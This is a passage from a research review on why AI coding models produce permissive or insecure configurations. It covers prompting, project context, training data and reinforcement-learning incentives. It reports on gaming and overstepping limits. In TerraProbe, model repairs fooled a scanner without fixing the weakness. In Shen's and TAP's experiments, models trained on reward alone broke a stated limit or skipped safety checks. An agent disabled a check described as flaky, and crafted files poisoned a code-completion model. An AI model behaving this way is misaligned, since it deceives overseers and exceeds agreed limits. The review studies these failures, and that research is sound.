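Vanta summarizes the effect of the sentence as 23 to 50 points. That range leaves out the login service, which gained at most 7 points, and Opus 5's database template, which gained 12.

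Without the sentence, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both left out access logs and old file versions for the bucket, mandatory encryption of database connections, and encryption and a deletion schedule for uploaded files. Most of these appeared with the sentence. The items still missing were mainly in the login service, where no model provided a way to add a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, or to close the accounts of people who leave. All the login services also failed an item about cookie settings, although Vanta concedes that the item may not apply because the services it describes used tokens instead of cookies. Counting that item as satisfied would raise Opus 5's score with the sentence from 89% to 96%.

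Most of these controls concern encryption, records and recovery, so the percentages measure thoroughness more than openness. The dangerous constructions in the functional-only programs are closer to permissive configuration:

- Fable 5's upload handler ran the Flask debugger and let anyone download documents without logging in.
- Opus 4.8's upload handler also let anyone download documents, and one of its pages listed every stored name and email address.
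- Opus 5's database template would delete a database outside production without a final backup.

None of these problems appeared in the versions written with the sentence. Vanta found the upload problems only after extending its list of dangerous acts, so we can't use them to estimate how often such problems occur, only to confirm that they can. Vanta found no public buckets or weakly protected passwords in any of the 24 programs.

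Opus 5 handled missing context by writing a template that keeps a final backup in production and skips it elsewhere. But the template sets the environment to "dev" by default, so anyone who overlooks that setting would get the less protected version.

The sentence named no controls, so the models must already have had the knowledge to add them. It is less clear why they had left them out before. The sentence said the data was sensitive but also served as a request for compliance, and either could have caused the improvement. The upload task hints that making it clear that data is personal may not be enough. Even its functional-only prompt asked for people's names and email addresses, yet Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 met only half the checklist.

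With one program per combination, a difference of one or two checklist items could be chance. Gains of three to seven items are harder to explain that way. The experiment used only one family of models and one wording of the sentence. Vanta, which wrote the checklists, sells compliance services. The models may also have treated the task as a demonstration because the folder was empty. If so, the functional-only scores understate how well the same models would do inside a mature project.

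### When does a protection appear unasked?

Vanta had expected the models to protect login code well and infrastructure poorly. It predicted 40% to 60% for the database template, which scored 77% even with the two weaker models. It then proposed a different explanation, that models add a security control without being asked when it is part of how people normally write that kind of code.

Hashing passwords is a standard part of writing a login page. A Terraform database has named settings for encryption, backups and deletion protection, and the models filled them in. The S3 tool was a Python program, in which one call creates a bucket and another uploads a file. Securing the bucket takes several more calls, but the program runs without them.

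AWS's defaults explain part of this contrast, because AWS has automatically encrypted new buckets and blocked public access to them since 2023. Crediting the S3 tool with both protections narrows its gap with the database template from 30 points to 17. It would also reduce the sentence's average effect on the S3 tool from 43 points to about 30, assuming the versions with the sentence were already credited with both.

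Vanta formed the hypothesis after seeing results from only four tasks, so the hypothesis still needs to be tested on new ones. It also combines two possible causes. Models might reproduce what is common in code they have seen, or they might include a protection when it takes one line and skip it when it takes several. Testing common protections that need several lines, and rare ones that need only one, would help separate the two. Tenzai's results fit either explanation, since its agents reliably used safe database calls but almost never limited login attempts, which usually takes extra code.

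### When the request itself is insecure

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* seems to contradict Vanta. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 89 requests for Ansible and Puppet files, which configure servers automatically. Asking explicitly for secure code raised the share of fully secure answers from 7% to only 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini.

The difference probably arises mainly because the requests invite insecure code. One asked the model to encrypt passwords with SHA-1, an outdated algorithm. Another asked for secure code to do an unrelated job but supplied a file in which signature checks on software packages were off, and GPT-4o left them off. In such cases, a general request for security conflicts with something specific in the prompt, whereas nothing conflicted with Vanta's sentence.

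Asking for security made the models more likely to warn users about insecure code. GPT-4o's share of insecure answers without a warning fell from 75% to 44%. Assuming every answer was secure, insecure with a warning, or insecure without one, the share of insecure answers with a warning rose from 17% to about 39% for GPT-4o and from 37% to about 58% for Gemini. The models often recognized the weakness but wrote it anyway, so more knowledge would not have helped in those cases.

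The scoring also differed, with Firouzi and colleagues counting only fully secure answers and Vanta counting the share of controls present. If Vanta had required a perfect checklist, its models would have passed none of the 12 functional-only tasks and 6 of the 12 with the sentence. Vanta's models were also much newer, which could explain some of the difference in how much asking helped. Few of the Firouzi scenarios are likely to concern access. In the 341 insecure scripts behind them, the most common problems were hard-coded secrets (154) and suspicious comments such as "TODO" (75). Only 22 scripts granted administrator rights by default or listened on every network address.

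Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, compared vague and conflicting requests in a single experiment with eight models, testing each request with and without added security guidance. Vague requests, such as "implement a login API", led to vulnerable code 66% of the time. Requests that conflicted with good practice, for instance by asking to turn off certificate checks, did so 52% of the time. The guidance reduced vulnerabilities in every model, but it helped least with the conflicting requests, where it turned up to 19% of answers from secure to vulnerable and the net improvement fell to 12 points. This supports the explanation that Firouzi's requests, and not just the older models, limited the benefit of asking for security.

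### Longer instructions for whole applications

Larger tests of new applications found an effect in the same direction as Vanta's. In Andročec's six pairs of web applications, adding a list of security requirements cut confirmed problems from 51 to 24. The follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), covered 100 application designs. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built every design with and without one paragraph requiring specific protections, such as hashing passwords and restricting users to their own records.

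Scanner findings fell by 35% for Claude Code and 31% for Codex. Most of the improvement came from security headers, cookie settings and error messages that no longer revealed internal details. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. The reduction was larger in the two simpler groups of applications (37% and 41%) than in the two more complex ones (30% and 26%), though that difference might be chance. A real difference would make sense, because larger applications need about the same headers as smaller ones but need access checks in more places.

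Adding the paragraph listing protections to the prompt also doubled the average number of packages that an application declared directly, from about three to more than six. Among JavaScript applications whose designs had no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 45% when it did not. The agents apparently treated the list of protections as a list of features to build. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number per package did not rise. A fixed list can remind a model of protections, but the model must still work out which ones the application needs.

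Instructions may also work better in new projects than in existing ones. Andročec contrasts these results with those from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in existing open-source projects. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the vulnerability did not help. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, also notes that most working solutions in SusVibes remained insecure despite the hints. Andročec's explanation is that an agent starting a new project reads the instruction just as it chooses the settings, whereas in an existing project someone has already chosen them.

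### Does it help to describe the situation?

Describing the system that code was for, without mentioning security, did not clearly make the code safer in *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026). Such a description should help if models leave out protections because they don't know what is at stake. Six models wrote short Python functions from either generic prompts or prompts that described a system, such as a nuclear reactor monitor or a hospital's patient records. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the code from generic prompts and 11.4% from prompts with a described system, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate was 10.5% when the system was an online shop or a teaching site, so the models took no special care with the reactor or the hospital.

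This is some evidence against the idea that models would be much safer if they knew the stakes. But the researchers changed parts of several tasks when they added the descriptions, which makes the comparison less reliable. The scanners also flagged code in only three of the nine tasks and missed obvious flaws in others. More fundamentally, most of the tasks have the same secure answer everywhere. A database query should resist injection whether it runs in a power plant or a shop. The right access settings, however, depend on the situation, and *SecDrift* did not test network rules or access policies.

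*Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) included a prompt telling the model to assume that untrusted users might reach the code. Varying the prompts changed which weaknesses appeared but did not reduce them overall. A clear description of the task may matter more, since *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that vulnerabilities became more common as requests became less clear, complete and consistent.

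### Asking the user

A model that lacks a fact could ask for it. For the upload service, it could ask which addresses the administrators connect from and restrict SSH to those. But models are not very good at choosing such questions. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for finding them, reports that methods often miss necessary questions when they let the model decide whether to ask.

Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for cloud infrastructure in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*. They rewrote 300 IaC-Eval tasks as vague requests, such as a complaint that a database was slow for users in other regions. The model could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions, which a second model answered from a reference template.

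The researchers' method has the model draft about ten different designs, then uses a program to compare them. It finds a point on which the drafts differ, such as whether to include a particular network component, and has the model ask about it. It then discards the drafts that conflict with the answer and repeats the process. With five questions, designs from Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65 out of 100 for structural similarity to the reference, compared with 53 when the model chose its own questions. The match on exact resources and settings was much lower, at 32 and 26.

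A template can pass Terraform's checks without being what the user wanted, so errors could not have replaced the questions. About 90% of the templates passed on the first attempt, whichever method produced them.

The study did not measure security, and its method is a limited remedy for permissive defaults because it generates questions only about points on which the drafts differ. If all ten drafts opened port 22 to the whole internet, the user would never hear about it. A fixed list of questions about access would avoid that problem. *Curiosity by Design* (2025), which built a coding assistant that asks clarifying questions, left the question of whether they make code more secure to later research, and no published experiment appears to have tested this for access settings.

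A model can also leave a missing value blank. In Terraform, it could declare the administrators' addresses as an input with no default, and Terraform would not create the rule until someone supplied them. This is safer than guessing, for the same reason that blank bucket names were safer than wildcards in the AWS experiment.

### What the surrounding project shows

In an existing project, some of the missing facts may be in other files. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how much those files help. They took 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, removed the code around each flaw, and asked six models to write it again. Functional tests checked whether the new code worked, and a real exploit checked whether an attacker could break it. The models were not told that the tasks involved security.

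When the models saw only the file they were editing, 56.9% of their answers worked, but only 12.6% both worked and were secure. These rates are low partly because every task comes from code where human programmers had left a vulnerability. A general security reminder raised the secure share by 1.3 points. The share rose to 24.8% when the models were shown the project's relevant safeguards, such as its permission rules, and the path an attacker's input would take. On the 25 access-control tasks, the same information raised it from 2.0% to 17.6%.

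Insecure code nearby had the opposite effect. When one insecure example was added, the share of answers that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still in view. Unrelated code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. An earlier review, *SoK* (2025), found no effect from single examples of insecure code. It used short functions, so the results may differ because models are more likely to imitate code from the project they are working on.

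Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents load at the start of every session, are another source of context. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote files that discouraged defensive checks in general terms and tested them with three agents on 36 tasks. The share of secure answers changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result contrasts with Han's experiment, in which a paragraph calling one specific check flaky led the agent to disable it in all 20 runs. Agents may follow a claim about a particular check more readily than general advice.

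Instruction files that ask for security might do more good, but most projects don't have them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security content in only 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports that storing security requirements in an assistant's memory reduced vulnerable code, but it tested this on a few dozen requests where a stored preference for insecure code had caused the vulnerabilities. Vanta has published an instruction file based on SOC 2 but has not tested it, nor did it test whether well-secured code nearby would improve the models' defaults.

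### Missing facts and unused knowledge

The tasks in *A.S.E 2.0* also help distinguish information a model lacks from information it has but doesn't use. In 38 of the 145 tasks, the model could work out the necessary protection from the request and the file it was editing. In another 99, it needed code from elsewhere in the project. Only eight tasks lacked the information altogether. An agent able to search the project could have found what it needed in most cases.

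In a separate test of three agent setups, only 9% of the agents' searches named a security concept. The agents came across the relevant safeguard in 27% to 36% of runs, and when they did, they failed to use it 41% of the time.

Supplying more security information exposed the second problem, which is that models can ignore or misuse it. When Yu and colleagues selected context to help the code work, 20.6% of answers worked but were exploitable, and their context contained no adequate safeguard. Another 10.7% worked but were exploitable because the model ignored or misused a safeguard that was in the context. When they selected context for security, the share with no adequate safeguard in the context fell to 12.3%, but the share with an ignored or misused safeguard rose to 21.3%. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) found similarly that relevant documentation prevented many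 mistakes in Java programs but did not ensure that the model met every requirement. *SoK* (2026), a later review of secure code generation, uses the term "knowledge–actuation gap" for this pattern, in which models usually know the relevant security concepts but often fail to turn them into secure code.

In a task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The project had a specific permission for such changes, but the rule was in a different file. When the models saw only the file they were editing, none of their 18 answers was secure. With general security advice, one was. Some of the other attempts accepted anyone who was logged in, which was too broad, and some demanded administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who needed access. When the models saw the actual rule, 12 of the 18 answers were secure. Four others checked the right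 permission, but only after the program had processed the request.

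## Do the habits come from tutorials and public code?

The habits probably come in part from tutorials and public code, which contain many settings that are too open or lack protections. In one experiment, removing flawed examples from a model's training data made the model write far fewer flawed Python functions. But no published study appears to have repeated this experiment with cloud templates or access policies. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why scanners flag more problems in models' templates than in engineers' templates.

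When someone asks for a storage bucket, a model trained to predict text tends to write the settings that accompanied similar descriptions in its data. Many of those settings come from people who wanted their code to work on the first try. A policy with `"Resource": "*"` works in every reader's account, whereas a policy limited to one bucket fails until the reader fills in the bucket's name. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, calls insecure but working code the "path of least resistance" for a model trained on public repositories.

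How common a setting is in examples of the same task matters more than how common it is in public code overall. A flaw might appear in 5% of all public functions but in nearly every published example of one kind of program. A model asked to write that kind of program would then probably reproduce the flaw.

### What public infrastructure code contains

Public Terraform files often lack the same protections that models leave out. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) reports that AWS files on GitHub passed only 25.9% of checks for encrypting stored data and 15.4% of checks for logging and monitoring. Vanta's models also tended to omit encryption and logs when the prompt didn't mention security. Azure files did badly on access settings too, passing 32.3% of checks on default administrator privileges.

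Reyes and colleagues trained small models to repair Terraform files. They collected 6,149 public scripts, and the scanner Trivy found 27,557 misconfigurations in them, or about 4.5 per script. Some public templates also have open settings by default. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) describes several whose default CORS setting is a wildcard, which applies unless the person deploying the template changes it.

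The largest figure for administrator access needs more care. *TerraProbe* reports that 84.5% of surveyed Terraform repositories contain a flaw called "admin by default", and cites this as confirmation that overly permissive IAM policies are widespread. It attributes the number to a 2025 conference paper by Vo, Dao and Fukuda about using language models to find "code smells" (patterns that suggest a problem without proving one) in Terraform files.

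*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) defines this smell as making a default user an administrator, and gives the example of a script that sets both the username and the password to "admin". That definition has little to do with IAM policies, so unless Vo and colleagues broadened it, their figure is weak evidence about how many permissions Terraform policies grant.

The smell was also much rarer in earlier measurements. *GLITCH* (2022), a paper on a smell detector, found it in 5.7% of Ansible scripts, 1.7% of Chef scripts and 1.5% to 5.2% of Puppet scripts, depending on the collection. These are shares of scripts, and a repository with many scripts is more likely to contain at least one with the smell. But this probably explains only part of the difference. Reyes and colleagues used about four scripts per repository. If each script had an independent 5.7% chance of containing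 the smell, about 21% of repositories that size would have it. Reaching 84.5% would take about 32 scripts per repository. A broader definition, a more sensitive detector or a real difference between Terraform and the older tools could account for the rest.

### A file server that developers copied for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one flaw from sample code to working projects and then to chatbots. The flaw is in a small web server meant to share the files in one folder. The server adds the path in a visitor's request to the folder's location and returns whatever file is there. Each `../` in the path moves up one level, so if the folder is `/home/myapp/`, a request for `../../etc/passwd` returns a system file from outside the folder, which gives strangers far more access than the task needs.

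The oldest copy the researchers found was a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. Commenters warned that it was unsafe in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted it was fine. The code also appeared in Mozilla's developer documentation from 2015 until a correction in 2022, and in a Stack Overflow answer on a page with over 758,000 views. Several programming courses taught it. The researchers found 1,756 public projects that they could exploit.

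The flaw lasted partly because the obvious test doesn't reveal it. Web browsers and the command-line tool curl normally remove each `../` before sending a request, so a developer who tries the attack with either one sees it fail. An attacker can use a program that sends the path unchanged.

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked eight chatbots, ten times each, to write a file server without third-party libraries. When the request did not mention security, 76 of the 80 programs had the flaw. Asking the chatbots to secure those programs reduced the number to 42. When the first request asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable.

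These results are consistent with the chatbots having learned the flawed code from its many copies. But joining two paths and reading the file is also the simplest way to write the program, so a model might do it without having seen a flawed example. Comparing this flaw with one that is just as easy to write but rare in public code would help show which explanation is right. The request also ruled out libraries that could have handled the path safely, and the chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and early versions of Microsoft's Copilot, are now old.

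### Tutorials and official documentation

Tutorials also leave out protections to keep their examples short. According to Include Security's *The AWS Console and Terraform Security Gap* (2026), many Terraform tutorials for AWS databases omit `storage_encrypted`, the setting that encrypts the stored data. ChatGPT 5.2 also omitted the setting when the firm asked how to create such a database, but identified the omission when asked to consider security. This is only one request, and it concerns encryption rather than access, but it shows that the model can leave out a protection it is able to identify.

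Sometimes the official instructions describe the open setting. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer by default. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, point out that the documented way to serve several users is to set `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`, which makes the program listen on all of the computer's network connections. This setting does not block outsiders, though a firewall still can.

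Some change like this is necessary because colleagues on other machines can't use a program that refuses outside connections. A tighter setup might listen only on the office's private network or put a login in front of the program. But a model asked to "let my team use this Ollama server" can follow the documentation exactly and still write a configuration that is open to the internet if there is no firewall.

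Hammouchi and Lenzini describe a similar division of responsibility in Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines. Its control dashboard has no login by design, because the developers assume a firewall protects it. Attackers exploited exposed Ray systems in a campaign known as ShadowRay. The researchers also cite a measurement of 320,102 publicly reachable language model services, which found that many lacked authentication.

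The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, shows how a protection can become rare when it is optional. MCP gives models a common interface to outside tools, such as a database or a command line. Its specification makes OAuth, a standard way of authorizing access, optional, so an example with no login still follows the specification. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% had no OAuth. Across the 640 servers it confirmed, 687 tools could run shell commands without access controls.

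Some of the servers without OAuth may use another kind of login, and others may be public on purpose. Popular hosting services add to the exposure by giving each new server a public address without requiring authentication. The results show what MCP code is in circulation, but neither Padilla nor Hammouchi and Lenzini tested what models write when asked for a server. Models may have written some of the exposed servers. As model-written code accumulates in public repositories, it will become harder to tell whether a model learned a habit from people or from earlier models.

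### Does changing the training data change the code?

Flawed code reaches the datasets that models learn from. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a public training collection with almost 600 million distinct files. They matched each file against the change histories of nearly all open-source projects and found that 17% had a newer version. Of those newer versions, 17% fixed a bug, so about 3% of the files in the collection had bugs that someone had already fixed elsewhere. Even the cleaned, deduplicated version contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

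This method probably misses most permissive configuration, because it detects a problem only after somebody has fixed it. A template with an unnecessary wildcard still works, so its author may never go back to it. In the full collection, 58% of the files had never changed since they were created.

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of cause and effect in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, to check about 4.4 million Python functions with descriptions from an earlier version of The Stack. It flagged 4.98% of the functions. Most of its 686 rules concerned security, and the rest covered other issues such as correctness and maintainability.

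The researchers trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model, on all the functions. They trained another copy after removing the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Each copy then wrote new functions from the same 551,641 descriptions. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% from the second, a reduction of 63%. The two copies did about equally well at writing functions that worked.

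The two copies differed only in their training examples, so the flawed functions must have caused most of the first copy's flaws. The experiment also suggests that such habits are easier to change than *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* implies when it calls later correction an "uphill battle". The model had already been trained on two trillion tokens of text, most of it code, before the researchers gave it the cleaned examples.

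The same reduction may not occur with cloud settings, for two reasons. Semgrep both cleaned the data and evaluated the results, so the second copy may have learned to avoid only the flaws Semgrep detects. Missing protections may also be harder to filter out than dangerous lines, because whether code needs a protection such as a login limit depends on the rest of the application.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a similar but smaller experiment. They removed the 6% of 113,811 Python functions that Bandit flagged and compared models trained with and without them. Both models wrote mostly broken code, and their security differed on only one of the five test prompts. On that prompt, only the model trained on the filtered data tried to protect a database query from injection. This result is consistent with the larger experiment but adds little evidence.

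Adding bad examples has the opposite effect. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, in which models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of vulnerable functions in their training data rose. Those datasets had fewer than 700 functions, so each bad example had much more influence than it would in ordinary training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an essay on using models to build and test software, also cites an attack in which a handful of crafted files steered a code completion model toward insecure suggestions.

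By contrast, the 2025 review *SoK* found that a single flawed example in the prompt made no clear difference, raising the rate of flaws by 1.0% to 5.5%.

### Why similar results across vendors prove little

People often argue for the training-data explanation on the grounds that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models differed only slightly. Shaw suggests that the models' results on GenIaC-SecBench fall in a narrow range because the models have something in common.

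The companies probably train on much of the same public code. But models can also get similar scores because they are given the same tasks and checked with the same scanners. The requests for insecure settings in Shaw's benchmark probably had this effect. The companies may also use similar post-training methods, so a shared habit doesn't have to come from public code.

In *TerraProbe*, three models repaired real Terraform files. Among the repairs that reviewers could fully examine, 57.1% to 71.4% were deceptive, meaning they satisfied the scanner without removing the weakness. The paper found no significant difference between the models, but reviewers could fully examine only 14 of the main model's repairs to real files, too few to rule out a large difference. Nine of that model's ten deceptive repairs involved the same Checkov rule, so the similarity between models may have more to do with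 that rule than with their training. *TerraProbe* lists three possible causes of deceptive repairs: biased training data, gaps in the scanner's rules, and prompts that don't explain the purpose of a check. It leaves their relative importance to later research.

Stronger evidence would come from models with different training data taking the same test, as in Improta and colleagues' experiment with Python.

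### Can imitation make a model worse than engineers?

In Shaw's size-matched comparison, models' templates have 3.5 times as many findings per resource as engineers' templates overall, and about twice as many in files with 2 to 20 resources, where miscounting matters less. If models reproduced engineers' choices in the same proportions, the two rates would be about equal.

One possible reason is that models exaggerate common choices. Before writing each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a low temperature makes it favor the most probable ones. Shaw ran the models without extended thinking at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each probability to the fifth power and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose engineers omit a protection in 60% of their templates, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. If the choice comes down to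 a single word, the probability that the model omits the protection is:

```
0.6^5 / (0.6^5 + 0.4^5) = 0.88
```

Good habits become more common in the same way. If engineers include a protection in 90% of templates, the model will include it almost every time. This could help explain the mix of good and bad habits in the applications Tenzai tested.

Exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. A model that always makes the more common choice will omit a protection every time if engineers omit it more than half the time, which less than doubles those omissions. It will also never omit the protections that engineers usually include, which lowers its total. To have even twice as many findings overall, the model would probably have to be imitating something worse than the engineers' templates in Shaw's sample.

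The habits could come from tutorials. Many of Shaw's human-written templates come from AWS's own collection, which AWS staff review, while an ordinary tutorial may leave out every setting its lesson doesn't need. Running Shaw's three scanners on tutorials and forum answers of the same size would test this. If the scanners flag about as many problems in them as in the models' templates, imitation could explain the gap. If they flag about as many as in the human-written templates, something else must be making the models worse.

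Simple imitation doesn't explain access policies as well. Wildcards are common in public serverless applications, and Yeboah-Duako and Datta identify them as the main cause of excess permissions there. But when Filieri and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a program's code, the policies it wrote allowed only about 45% more actions than necessary. A model that copied typical public policies would probably have granted much more. The code showed which operations the program performed, so the model could rely less on common patterns.

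Imitation can also explain why models write more protections when the prompt mentions security. Public text includes hardening guides as well as tutorials, and a request that mentions an audit resembles the guides. But an explanation that fits both careless and careful answers is hard to disprove. A proper test would measure how often each setting appears in public examples of a task, then use those frequencies to predict what models write for the same task. No published study appears to have done this for cloud settings.

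### When the platform changes and the examples don't

Examples can stay public after the defaults they were written for have changed. The AWS files studied in *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* passed only 10.3% of the checks for outdated features. Corrections also spread slowly. Mozilla fixed its copy of the vulnerable file server in 2022, but the copy on Stack Overflow was still vulnerable when Akhoundali and colleagues wrote their paper.

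The danger of a learned habit depends partly on a platform's defaults, which can change over time and differ between platforms. Older S3 examples that don't mention public access are safer now than they used to be, because new buckets are private by default. According to Include Security, leaving encryption out of a Terraform database template is a problem on AWS but not on Azure or Google Cloud, where the defaults are more consistently secure. A model could therefore imitate tutorials equally closely on all three platforms and produce a less secure database only on AWS.

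New platforms such as MCP can help separate old habits from the influence of current documentation. A model whose training data ends before November 2024 can't have learned from MCP examples. Researchers could give such a model the MCP specification and ask for a server, with and without the official sample code. If the model leaves out authentication only when it sees the samples, the samples are the likely cause. If it does so either way, it may be carrying over a habit from older web services or writing the shortest server that works.

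## Does rewarding task success favour broad access?

Rewarding task success can favour broad access, but only when training tasks fail if a policy is too tight and the grader ignores excess permissions. No published experiment appears to have tested this with cloud permissions. In the closest experiment, a small model rewarded only for completing work went from exceeding a stated limit in 27% of attempts to exceeding it in 75%. However, leading models often write policies that are too narrow, which is hard to explain if their training strongly rewarded breadth.

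### Why a broad policy can earn more

In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests that check only whether the software works.

Suppose a model has to write the IAM policy for the upload service, and the tests store a file and fetch it, so they catch missing permissions but not excess ones. In this invented example, a narrow policy works 75% of the time because the model sometimes misses a permission, a wildcard for the whole storage service works 95% of the time, and a wildcard for everything works 99% of the time. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average rewards are 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99, so the broadest policy gets the highest reward.

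GRPO, a widely used training method, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, eight with narrow policies and eight with full wildcards. Six of the narrow attempts and all eight wildcard attempts pass, so the average reward is 14/16, or 0.875. Each pass is 0.125 above that average, and each failure is 0.875 below it. The wildcard attempts therefore average 0.125 above and the narrow attempts 0.125 below, so training shifts the model toward wildcards.

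The training also makes the six narrow policies that passed more likely, so it could teach the model to identify the right permissions. But the model would have to learn those permissions separately for each service, whereas a habit of writing wildcards helps with every task.

The incentive to grant broad access shrinks if the model can correct its mistakes. If an agent uses AWS's error messages to repair 90% of its failed narrow policies, the success rate for narrow policies rises from 75% to 97.5%, only 1.5 points below that of the full wildcard. A reward for finishing in fewer steps would widen the gap again.

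Human ratings could create a similar incentive. In some post-training, people compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. If raters judge templates by running them, they will favor broad permissions for the same reason that tests do. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that people who build software by prompting check whether it works but rarely inspect the code. Raters hired to judge code may be more careful, so the effect of ratings on permissions remains a conjecture.

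### Three training environments

The incentive depends on what the training environment does with the permissions. This table gives the average reward for each policy in three environments, again with invented numbers:

| Policy | Permissions enforced | Everything runs as administrator | Grader penalizes excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the actions that seem necessary | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Every action in one service | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
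| Every action on every resource | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

If the environment enforces permissions, as a real AWS account does, rewarding task success favours broad access. If everything runs as administrator, the policy has no effect on the tests, so all three policies earn the same reward. Training then does not push the model away from habits it already had, such as those it learned from public code.

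In the last column, the environment enforces permissions and the grader also deducts 0.30 for the service-level wildcard and 0.50 for the full one, so the narrow policy earns the most. Smaller deductions would also work if they exceeded the 0.20 and 0.24 that the wildcards gain through higher success. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) derives the general rule that a penalty changes which behavior is best only if it exceeds the extra reward available from breaking the limit. Enforcement still matters when there is a penalty, because if everything ran as administrator, a model could do best by writing a policy that allowed nothing.

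In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) built a grader that penalizes an agent for using more authority, such as writing files or reading secrets, than its task requires. They trained a small model three times and chose the most stable run for full evaluation. The share of episodes with excess-authority actions fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while task success rose to 99.27%.

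AI companies rarely describe their training environments in enough detail to show how those environments handle permissions. Running every attempt in a real cloud account would be slow and expensive, so many cloud tasks may not enforce permissions at all. One could test the reward explanation directly by training copies of one model in the three environments, then comparing the policies they write when a request states only what the program must do. The test could perhaps use the programs from the AWS experiment.

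### When breaking a limit pays

Shen's experiment resembles an environment in which breadth pays. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on simulated tasks that included completing computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but nothing stopped the model from exceeding it. Extra calls let the model finish more work, which earned more reward. These are the results on new jobs of this kind:

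| | Before training | Rewarded for work | Also penalized for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that exceeded the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Average work completed, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

All three versions met the minimum goal in every attempt, so the model didn't need to exceed the limit to complete the task. Training on work alone also made the model more capable. When Shen raised the limit to allow extra calls, the model's average work rose from 0.834 before training to 0.999 afterward. A developer who measured only completed work would have seen an improvement and missed the growing number of violations.

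The habit can become common even when most tasks don't reward it. In another comparison, only 25% of the training tasks offered more reward for breaking the limit. Early in training, the model gained reward by breaking the limit in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% when every task offered that incentive. After 128 rounds of training, the rate with the 25% mixture had risen to 97.9%. If cloud permissions behave similarly, a model could learn that broad access earns more reward even if most of its training tasks don't enforce permissions.

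This experiment differs from permissive defaults in two ways. Shen's model broke a limit stated in its instructions, whereas a permissive default usually breaks one that nobody mentioned. Training might change the unstated case more easily, because no instruction forbids the behaviour. But Shen selected tasks in which breaking the limit could always earn more than obeying it. A broad access policy earns more only when a narrow one would have failed, so the incentive for broad access could be much weaker.

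*TAP* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe under GRPO. The agents could act on a request immediately or first check whether it was safe. Acting immediately usually took fewer steps and earned more reward, but it caused harm in about 10% of episodes. Before training, agents avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of the risky episodes on one benchmark, mostly by checking first. They checked less often as training continued, because acting immediately earned more reward on average.

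Working out the right permissions is also an extra step that usually brings no immediate benefit. The incentive to skip it could be even stronger than in *TAP*, where harm occurred in some training episodes. In an ordinary coding environment, no attacker takes over the upload service, so a wildcard never causes harm that could lower the reward.

### When the tests pass either way

If tight and broad settings pass tests equally often, training a model to pass tests should leave its choice between them roughly unchanged. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Wrong programs sometimes passed the original tests, just as a policy that is too broad passes a functional test.

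After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. The original tests had rewarded many wrong programs, and a detailed audit found that nearly half of the apparent errors were real bugs. But the share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow during training. It also stayed flat in a second small model and fell in a third.

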